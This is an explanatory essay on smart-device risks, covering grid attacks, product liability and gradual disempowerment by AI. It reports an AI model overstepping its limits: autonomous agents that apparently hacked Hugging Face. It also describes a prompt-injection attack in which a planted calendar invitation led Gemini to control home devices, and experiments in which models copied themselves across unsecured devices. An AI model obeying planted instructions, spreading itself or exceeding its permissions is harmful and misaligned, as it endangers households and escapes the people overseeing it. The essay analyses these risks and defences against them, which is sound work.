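A hijacked heater or charger can change the demand for electricity, whereas a camera can only send data. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker switching on many high-power appliances together. In a model of the Polish grid in the summer of 2008, a 1% increase in demand overloaded some power lines. As each line shut down, its load moved to others, which then failed too, until 86% of the demand had lost its supply. The attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners, which draw about as much power as 30,000 car chargers at 7 kW each.

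That result depends on how the simulated grid responds. In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) modelled a large North American grid and its automatic protections in more detail. Some attacks split the grid into separate parts or made it disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest, but the protections generally prevented a complete blackout. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) replied in *MaDIoT 2.0* that an attacker who knew the state of the grid could do more damage by choosing when and where to attack.

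These studies make a local or partial power cut more plausible than a national one. They all rely on simulations, and nobody has publicly traced a blackout to hijacked appliances. Such attacks may be getting easier, though, as households buy more chargers and heat pumps. Many of these devices are controlled through their makers' servers, so an attacker could break into one company instead of 200,000 homes.

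The random delay on British chargers would help against an attacker who sends a false price, because the chargers would still respond at different times, but it would do little against an attacker who had taken over their software and could remove the delay.

### An invitation with instructions in it

An attacker can turn a language-model assistant against a home without breaking into a device. The model receives its owner's request in the same stretch of text as the emails or calendar entries it looks up. Prompt injection exploits the fact that the model can't reliably tell which parts of that text are instructions.

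In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that an attacker could control devices in a home through a calendar invitation. They put instructions into an invitation sent to a user of Google's Gemini assistant. When the user later asked about the week's appointments, Gemini read the invitation and followed the instructions, turning off the lights, opening the shutters and switching on the boiler in a flat in Tel Aviv. All the devices worked properly, and the commands came from an assistant with permission to give them.

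The researchers told Google about the problem roughly six months before they published. Google added software to detect planted instructions and made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of action. It said it had not seen criminals use the technique. The demonstration took place in a prepared home, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

Prompt injection can also make devices in many homes fail together. Millions of households use the same few assistants, and wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others. An attacker can send a million invitations for very little money. Detection software has the same weakness, because an attacker who finds wording that gets past it in one home can try it in the next.

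### The warning about AI that spreads by itself

Mirai could infect many kinds of device, but a programmer had to adapt it to each new type of chip. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon do this work itself. Zhou and Freeman wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models might be only months away from copying themselves between devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Unlike ordinary malware, these models could adapt to unfamiliar devices on their own. They might take days to double in number, but no one could shut them all off from a central point.

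Their experiments tested parts of this separately. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get an AI model running on nine types of hardware, from small developer boards to large servers, and succeeded on eight. This is the best support for the claim about unfamiliar devices, but the model was only setting up software on machines it was allowed to use and did not have to break into them.

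In another test, the researchers connected 15 television boxes costing about $55 each and ran one model across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, a 52-token reply, the average length for Xiaomi's home assistant, would take more than two minutes. Anthropic estimated that a model running this slowly would need one to six days to set itself up on a new device.

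Only the last experiment involved spreading. The researchers built a closed network of eight simulated Android devices, left them without passwords, and gave an AI agent control of one. GLM-5.2, an openly available model, reached all eight in four of five attempts and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for a television box, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. No small model completed the sequence by itself.

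Nobody has shown a model that both fits on cheap devices and spreads between them unaided. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Their projection is about general ability, but a real attack would also have to deal with passwords, slow connections and owners unplugging their devices.

Security specialists disagreed about how seriously to take it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Michael Bailey, who worked on the 2017 Mirai study, told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but that they will mainly change how much work attackers have to do. He also thinks a practical version would put a small program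 on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere. Such a botnet would be faster than one that copies a whole model onto every device, and defenders might be able to cut it off from the source of its instructions.

Bruce Schneier, who teaches at Harvard, rejected the idea that nobody could stop such a program. "Turn the power off and it goes away," he told Scripps News in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. That is true of one television box, but with two million, each owner would have to learn that theirs was infected. The owners of the cameras infected by Aisuru evidently did not.

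### Defences and what they leave open

Most of the defences are older than language models. A household can put its cameras and appliances on a separate network, such as the guest network many routers offer, so that a hijacked camera can't easily reach the family's laptop. The camera can still use its internet connection to join an attack on somebody else, and separation doesn't help if the intruder comes in through the maker's server. The router is also one of the devices attackers target most.

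An internet provider can restrict that remaining connection. During the Mirai attacks, some providers told customers that their devices were infected and limited those customers to a short list of safe websites until they fixed the problem. Anthropic suggests doing this again, and points out that a television box downloading several gigabytes of AI model would be easy to notice. An ordinary botnet that sends short bursts of traffic would be harder to spot.

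Device makers can protect their software updates by signing them. The maker uses a secret key to calculate a code, called a signature, for each update, and the device installs the update only if the signature is valid. This keeps out a stranger's software, provided nobody steals the key, but it doesn't prevent the maker's own mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Sending an update to 1% of devices a day before the rest would catch many such faults. The delay does little harm unless attackers are already using the flaw that the update repairs.

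Many cheap devices never receive updates. Schneier said that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy another. Britain now bans easily guessed default passwords. This closes Mirai's original route into new products, but older ones are still in use.

Local fallback lets a device do its basic job without a server. Bird & Bird notes that British chargers must remain usable when they lose their network connection. Eight Sleep's beds can now work offline too. Fallback deals well with outages, but it doesn't help when an attacker already controls the device, and a Bluetooth link gives someone nearby another way to try to get in.

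The most useful check against prompt injection is to make the user confirm risky actions, such as opening a door or turning on an oven. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce this, because planted text might cause the model to skip the confirmation. Each request has to show the user exactly which action they are approving, and requests have to be rare enough that people still read them. Confirmation does not protect against an attacker who sends commands directly to the device.

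Variety limits how far any one failure can spread. If ten suppliers each provide a tenth of the pumps and run separate servers, a server failure stops 100,000 pumps instead of a million. Failures will happen about ten times as often, so the average number of stopped pumps stays the same, but a region can cope with smaller failures more easily. However, each supplier has to find and repair its own flaws, and some will do it badly.

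The suppliers also have to use different components and services. The attackers in Help Net Security's report were trying to exploit a ten-year-old flaw in a Realtek software kit, which manufacturers build into products sold under other names. Ten brands of pump may likewise use the same chip, rent servers from the same cloud company, or send requests to the same language model. During the Amazon outage, some customers in other parts of the world lost access to a data service because a defect made it check their identities in Virginia. If Amazon's engineers missed that dependence, a farmer comparing pumps in a shop is unlikely to find a similar one.

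## Who is responsible when a device acts by itself

When a device injures somebody despite its technical defences, a court may have to decide who pays. The answer depends on the country and on when the device went on sale.

Ilona is 82 and lives alone in a house outside Budapest. In February 2027 her son buys her a heating controller that a German importer has just brought in from Taiwan. In January 2029 the maker sends out an update with a mistake in the table that converts the sensor's resistance into degrees. Ilona's controller starts reading 15 degrees too high, so it keeps the boiler off and shows 20 while her living room cools to 5. She feels cold, looks at the display and goes to bed. Two nights later a pipe bursts in the loft, and her son finds her with hypothermia.

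### Before the sale

The maker owes Ilona less than it will owe later customers, because the European Union is introducing its rules in stages. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that connect to a network or another device, will require makers to assess security risks before sale, choose secure default settings and repair flaws during a support period. That period must last at least five years, or the product's expected life if that is shorter (Springlex, 2024). These duties will apply only to units that enter the market on or after 11 December 2027, ten months too late to cover Ilona's.

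The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, may not cover her controller. Its strictest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. AI inside a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and EU product law requires an outside body to check the product. In July 2026 the EU rewrote the definition of a safety component. The new wording, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health. A heating controller arguably fits both the exclusion and the exception, because people buy it for convenience but can freeze when it fails.

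The requirement for an outside check is probably the bigger obstacle. Checks that concern only radio interference no longer count, which seems to exclude a separate Wi-Fi controller like Ilona's. A controller built into a gas boiler might qualify, because gas appliances need an outside safety check.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the same amendments, also postpones the high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. (For uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, the date is 2 December 2027.) If at least one unit of a model is sold before the product rules apply, identical units are exempt, even if they are made years later, until the design changes significantly.

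The table shows which rules would apply to the same controller if it entered the EU market on different dates.

| Unit enters the market | Liability rules | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act's high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1985 directive | Incident reports only | No |
| February 2027 | New directive | Incident reports only | No |
| January 2028 | New directive | All duties | No |
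| September 2028 | New directive | All duties | Only if it is high-risk and a new or redesigned model |

The liability and security rules that apply to a device depend on when the maker or importer first supplied that particular unit. If Ilona's son bought a controller in February that had sat in a warehouse shop since November 2026, it would come under the old liability rules, and he would have no easy way of knowing.

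### While the controller is running

Under the 1985 directive, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product, so it could often avoid liability for a mistake in a later update. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, removes this defence for software within the maker's control. It counts software as a product and makes the maker liable both for a bad update and for failing to send an update needed for safety. A product is not defective merely because a better version exists. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that the maker keeps control for as long as it can send updates.

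Other houses with the same sensor would be cooling at the same time as Ilona's, so an early warning could have saved her. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which describes the site in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also tell the affected users. These reporting duties apply to older products too.

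Whether a faulty conversion table counts as a security incident is debatable. The definition includes anything that weakens a product's ability to protect the availability or integrity of important functions. The first warning must state whether the maker suspects a malicious act, which implies that accidents can qualify. But the drafters evidently had attackers in mind, and a maker could decide in good faith that an arithmetic error isn't a security matter. Filing a report does not in itself increase the maker's liability, which removes one reason not to report. The EU's general product safety law separately requires makers to report accidents that kill or seriously injure someone, but those reports can't prevent the first death or injury.

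Ilona's son could also have monitored the controller himself. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given people who own or rent a connected product the right to get the data it generates free of charge, and to have the maker send that data to a company of their choice. The temperature readings would have helped him little, because they would have shown a comfortable 20 degrees. The useful clue would have been that the boiler had not run for 30 hours in January.

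### What the victim has to prove

Ilona must prove that the controller was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users, and a maker can foresee that old people will rely on heating in winter.

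Her log shows a warm house, while the ambulance crew's thermometer and the burst pipe show a freezing one. That contradiction should make her claim plausible, which is enough for the court to order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as its test results and other customers' complaints. The court presumes that the controller was defective if the maker refuses, or if she shows that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she has established the defect, the court also presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect, as frozen pipes are of a heating failure.

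Ilona's case is simple because a thermometer can reveal the mistake. If a trained model had classified the house as empty for reasons no engineer could reconstruct, she might never find the fault. Under the directive, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

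It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence, which member states may abolish, would be hopeless for a wrong conversion table but might work for strange behaviour by a learned model. It can ask the court to reduce the payment if Ilona was partly to blame, perhaps for ignoring a warning. It cannot use its terms and conditions to exclude liability, and an attack by a hacker would not reduce what it owes.

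Ilona can claim for her injury and for the ruined ceilings and furniture, but not for the controller itself. If the ice also wrecked the boiler, she can claim for that because she bought the controller separately, though she could not if the boiler's maker had built the controller in. A company that owned the house would get nothing under the directive, which compensates only people.

Ilona can sue the Taiwanese maker or the German importer. If she could identify neither, she could ask the shop to name a supplier, and the shop would become liable if it failed to do so within a month. She has three years to sue from the day she learns of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right normally expires ten years after the unit entered the market, which in her case is February 2037, although heating controllers can last fifteen years. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year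 period.

Because this is a directive, each member state has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Hungary, where Ilona lives, was the only one that had done so by June, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, Matheson reports. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law until their parliament acts.

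For harm the directive doesn't cover, such as a higher gas bill, people still depend on contract law and national rules about fault. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed law meant to make claims about AI easier, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

### The same accident in Britain

Since April 2024, British rules have banned easily guessed default passwords on most connected consumer products. The rules also require makers to give a contact for reporting security flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. Makers can choose any period, however short, as long as they tell buyers. The rules would not have helped Ilona, whose controller failed without an attack.

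The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets British victims claim without proving fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that the Act typically covers AI only when it is inside a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. A heating controller meets that condition. But a maker can still defend itself under the Act by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, so a victim of a bad update might have to prove negligence instead.

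In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposed changes close to the EU's, including treating software and AI as products and presuming a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then need to legislate. Northern Ireland plans to adopt the EU directive, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so for some years claimants there may have a stronger case than those in England and Wales.

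### The same accident in the United States

In a real American case similar to Ilona's, a software fault drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats in January 2016, and their owners woke up to cold houses. Nick Bilton reported in the New York Times that Nest's terms of service required customers to settle disputes through private arbitration and barred them from joining a class action. The EU directive would override a term that took away a victim's right to compensation.

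Each US state has its own product liability law. In many states, a victim who blames the design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, which usually means paying an expert. Judges have disagreed about whether software alone is a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot app to go ahead. A thermostat is plainly a product, so an American in Ilona's position would have less trouble on that point.

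Federal agencies do little to compensate victims. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did in the privacy cases, but it doesn't award damages for injuries. Makers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about any defect that could create a substantial hazard, generally within 24 hours of learning of it. The Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for connected products, was launched at the White House in January 2025. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run it, withdrew that December after the Federal Communications Commission began examining the company's ties to China. The label is meant to certify that a product is protected against hackers, and it wouldn't show whether a device reads temperatures correctly.

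States have gone further with driverless cars, where the old rules assumed a human driver. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the driver for traffic offences. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of a traffic violation when there is nobody to ticket. The state can also restrict a whole fleet, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways. The Uber crash in Tempe shows what can happen without clear rules. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

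Toys that talk are a newer concern. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to take precautions with users they know are children, and lets people injured by violations sue. The law was not written specifically for toys, but that same month a state senator introduced a bill to suspend sales of toys with chatbots for four years.

### Why make the maker pay

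Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to prevent such accidents whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

Suppose the Taiwanese company has sold 200,000 controllers. Testing its updates in a cold room with every type of sensor would cost €40,000. Without the tests, ten homes freeze, at an average loss of €25,000:

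10 × €25,000 = €250,000

The residents could each buy a separate alarm for €15, but that would cost €3 million in total. The maker can therefore prevent the accident for far less than anyone else, and it will run the tests if it has to pay for all ten homes.

That reasoning fails if few victims collect. If only one of the ten does, the maker saves money by skipping the tests and paying €25,000. Liability changes its decision only if it expects to pay for more than

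€40,000 ÷ €250,000 = 16%

of the damage. The EU's rules on evidence matter mainly for this reason. Home insurers may help as well, because an insurer that has paid Ilona can claim the money back from the maker. It has more patience and better lawyers than she does, and it may notice that several customers' pipes burst on the same night after the same update.

Liability is much weaker against small losses. Suppose the update also makes all the other houses half a degree too warm and adds €3 to each gas bill. The total is about €600,000, more than twice the damage from the frozen homes. Nobody will go to court over €3, and the directive doesn't cover that kind of loss anyway. A regulator that can fine the maker for the whole amount would work better, as would minimum standards that apply before sale. The same is true when a hijacked camera contributes a tiny share of an attack on a stranger's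 website.

A maker with no money has little to fear from either. A start-up with €30,000 left in the bank can lose no more than that, which is less than the tests cost. If it has closed by 2029, Ilona can turn to the importer, which may have closed too. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims with nobody left to sue, but doesn't require them to. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would deal with both problems better. If insurers could judge the risk, they would demand the tests before covering the start-up. Unclear law makes the risk harder to judge, and the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) gives helping insurers price new technology as one reason for clearer rules.

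### What makers object to

Makers and their lawyers complain about the cost of lawsuits and paperwork. The law firm Freshfields objects that the directive goes much further than bringing software within the old rules, and that it shifts the balance towards claimants and their lawyers. That is a fair description of the new presumptions, but it is less clear whether they will lead to a large increase in claims. Britain has had liability without fault for almost 40 years, and the Law Commission notes that there are few reported cases and that claimants face serious difficulties in proving a defect. Companies may have settled many other cases privately, but this record does not suggest that victims found it too easy to win.

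The complaint about paperwork has better support, some of it from the EU itself. According to the July 2026 regulation, complying with the AI Act had become a heavier burden than expected because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI. A small company can hardly design a product to meet standards that don't exist. But these delays don't show that the duties would be too expensive once the standards arrived.

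Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the duties excessive and argues that the postponement only bought time. Critics on the other side think the delay does damage. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warns that it gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems before the deadline. That worry is sensible because existing models are exempt, but connected products change so often that a company that rushed one out might lose its exemption at the next major redesign.

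There is some evidence for makers' argument that liability discourages invention. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American medical implants after lawsuits over failed jaw implants in the early 1990s frightened the chemical companies that supplied the plastics. Some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and patenting of implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. Software suppliers are in much the same position, because the EU directive makes the maker of a defective software component liable alongside the company that builds it into a product. The directive gives small software firms some protection by letting them agree with a manufacturer that it will not reclaim compensation from them, but victims can still sue those firms directly.

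An earlier American study, by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, found that moderate liability costs were associated with more spending on research, and only very high costs with less. Perhaps companies facing moderate costs spent the money on making their products safer. But *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, argues that legal costs are about as large as the payments victims receive, and that reputation and regulation already give makers of widely sold products good reasons to be careful.

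Their argument is weakest where customers can't tell what went wrong. A maker's reputation won't suffer if Ilona's family blames the boiler. Europe should eventually have better evidence, because the directive requires a public database of appeal court judgments. The Commission must also report by December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits, and on whether companies can get insurance.

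## What many small handovers of decisions could add up to

A court can make a manufacturer pay for Ilona's frozen house because a device failed and an expert can find the fault. But the court has no fault to find if every device works as intended and people still end up with less say over how their town runs.

Suppose a water company has 40 operators and needs 25 of them to run its pumps and valves by hand. Every year software takes over a few more routine decisions, the service improves slightly, and the company doesn't replace the three operators who retire. After five years it has 25 operators, and after six it has 22, too few to supply the town without the software. The sixth handover was no bigger than the first, and nobody decided that the company should become dependent. The operators have also lost influence, because a strike over unsafe water would achieve little now that the company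 hardly needs them.

Whether a whole society could drift in the same way depends on what the machines are like, how fast people adopt them, and why institutions serve people.

### Many minds and small improvements

Kelly doesn't expect machines to take charge, partly because he thinks intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of (*The AI Cargo Cult*, 2017). Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale, and a squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Human thinking is a specialised mixture that evolved for survival on this planet. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine built for every job should do each one worse than a machine built for that job. Kelly therefore expected hundreds of new kinds of mind that would work with people and be valuable mainly because they think differently.

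He also attacked what he calls "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem. Finding out how cells age takes experiments that last months or years, no matter how clever the experimenter is. He put the chance of a superhuman takeover above zero but thought it too low to guide policy.

Kelly's name for the future he does expect is "protopia", which he explains in *The Inevitable*. Each year is slightly better than the last. New technology brings nearly as many problems as benefits, but the small surplus builds up. If the surplus is 1% a year, then

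1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2

and life becomes twice as good in 70 years, supposing anyone could measure it, without a dramatic change in any one year. Small losses build up in the same way. A society might gain 1% a year in comfort while its citizens lost 1% a year of their influence over its institutions, which would halve that influence over the same 70 years. A single net figure would hide the loss.

The prediction about specialised minds looks about half right. Xiaomi's small model beat the much larger GPT-4o at household commands, as Kelly's point about trade-offs implies. But many makers now use a general model. FoloToy's bear ran on GPT-4o, Google's home speakers use Gemini, and the shops in San Francisco ran on Claude. Each product seems specialised but relies on a model that also writes software and answers legal questions, so one blind spot in that model can appear in thousands of products at once.

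Kelly also wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of exponential improvement in AI. There is now such evidence on at least one measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This finding covers one kind of ability, so it does not refute his objection to a single scale of intelligence.

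His argument is about one machine that outthinks humanity, but the water company's software only has to be cheaper than the operators to take over their decisions. It doesn't have to be superhuman, or even general.

### What people add to the team

Kelly's hope depends on people and machines doing better together than either does alone, and he cited chess as evidence. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which players could consult computers. Kelly reported in his Wired article that in a 2014 tournament, teams of humans and computers won 53 games, while programs playing alone won 42.

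Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who share much of Kelly's outlook, accept in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the human can now hardly do better than defer to the program. They consider chess unusual because it rewards fast calculation and most work does not.

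Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The two together tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. Combinations did better on creative tasks such as writing than on decisions, although few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

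The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. As models improve, more decisions will resemble spotting fake reviews, where adding a human partner lowered average accuracy. An employer may still want somebody there to notice a disaster or take responsibility, but can't justify the salary by expecting better average results.

### Skills that fade

People also seem to get worse at what devices do for them. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives did worse when finding their way without it. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, the heavier users' memory had declined more. Thirteen is a small sample, and the drivers chose for themselves how much to use navigation. But feeling that they had a poor sense of direction was not why the heavy users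 had turned to it, which makes it less likely that bad navigators simply use more navigation.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied a skill with more at stake, doctors' ability to find precancerous growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after doctors started using an AI system that highlights possible growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

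Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. Most could still handle the controls, but many had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and deciding what to do next. If that holds more widely, judgement, which cognification takes over, fades sooner than manual skill.

Losing a skill does little harm if the device is nearly always available and its failures have minor consequences. Few people regret that they can't read a table of logarithms. The water operators' skill is more like insurance. Maintaining it costs money every year, and a company that stops paying for it will look more efficient until the software fails.

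### The case that ordinary institutions are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, over decades. They separate four stages, each with its own speed: inventing a method, building products with it, deciding to use them, and the slow spread of use as laws and organisations adapt. A breakthrough in the laboratory speeds up only the first. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, but developers of driverless cars needed more than two decades, because they couldn't safely let cars learn by trial and error.

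They begin their argument about control by distinguishing a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or what people let it affect. They accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they think people can still decline to hand over power, as the designers of nuclear plants do when they automate the fast responses and leave operators in charge. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they added that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Permits, locked valves and budgets are examples. They expect controlling AI to make up more and more of human work.

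The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, and an outside evaluation found that it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show why medicine has to move slowly. But hundreds of hospitals were already using the tool when researchers published that finding, so the example also shows that the need for safety does not always slow adoption.

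Estimates of how much people use AI vary. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that 40% of American employees used AI at work, double the share two years earlier, and that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. Pew Research Center figures in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) are lower, with 21% of workers doing at least some of their work with AI in late 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use it. By their account, when about 40% of American adults had tried generative AI, it was helping with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

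The events of 2026 fit their view of adoption fairly well. AI spread quickly in software. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became common among developers within one to four years. The same report finds that medical AI often takes another three to five years to reach wide use after it matches doctors in research. California banned Waymo's taxis from freeways despite years of good injury figures. AI seems to spread fastest where people can easily undo its mistakes.

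That pattern might not last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case that a capable enough system could solve its own installation problems and learn each organisation's habits as it works, which no electric motor could do. It also notes that the weak economic effects so far are consistent with either slow adoption or the early part of a J-curve.

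Narayanan and Kapoor's guide held that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals doesn't seem particularly difficult. That view became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was arguably an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, such as giving agents fewer permissions. But it happened at one of the companies best equipped to prevent it, and a water company will have far fewer specialists.

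They have also changed their emphasis. In the 2025 guide, they said that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and that self-improvement would not remove the outside limits. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, and gave self-improvement as an example. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They don't think agents can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote in their first tests.

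The same announcement calls for serious reform of institutions. The original position relies on institutions to keep people in control, so the need for reform makes it less reassuring. The guide mentions that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does.

### Why institutions need people

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether institutions can control AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask whether institutions would still have a reason to serve people. They point out that citizens steer an economy or a state partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but that institutions also serve people because they can't run without them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need workers. It weakens if machines gradually replace people,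 even when every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

For more than a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and household spending makes up around 70% of demand. Producers meet consumers' needs because consumers have money, and most consumers earn that money because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break this cycle. A company that checks every AI decision is slower than one that doesn't. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software. Once a job looks likely to disappear, fewer people train for it, which increases the need for AI to do it.

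The milder result they describe is a rich society whose people own shares or receive public payments but make few of the decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. In their illustration, wages rise for some time before they collapse. Good wages today would therefore not be evidence against the theory, which makes it hard to test early enough for the result to be useful.

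Kulveit and colleagues argue that an idea that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a lasting idea could be. That limit weakens when machines produce, choose and pass on much of what people read and hear. AI companions also offer unlimited patience, which few friends can. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early case, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage. A toy that tells a small child stories every night may have more influence, though nobody has measured it.

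States depend on people for taxes, administration and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow historians who think that rulers extended schooling and political rights largely because they needed skilled workers and willing armies. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used machines for policing would need much less consent from its people.

Oil offers a partial test, because it also gives governments an income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that states that rely on oil exports tend to be less democratic, although later researchers have disputed how much of the difference oil causes. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests existing institutions can survive such an income, at least in a small country whose government still needs people for everything else.

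Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three losses reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect wages by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and persuasion. The researchers admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

Small smart objects probably contribute little to it. Most of the 96 decisions a pump makes each day are ones that nobody made before, so no worker loses bargaining power. But driverless taxis replace drivers, and the water company's software replaces operators. The argument applies best to objects that people used to be paid to run.

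### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback loops in their account only make matters worse, whereas historically people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. Recent events support his objection. California banned a fleet of taxis within days of the latest incidents, Texas sued five television makers, and only 10% of American adults in Pew's survey were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life.

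Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question, and their answer is the lobbying just described. It seems more convincing for slow changes that hurt nobody in particular than for visible ones. The cars in the construction zone made the news, but reporters probably won't cover the retirement of three water operators. Jedlička himself thinks the expectation of powerful AI may cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

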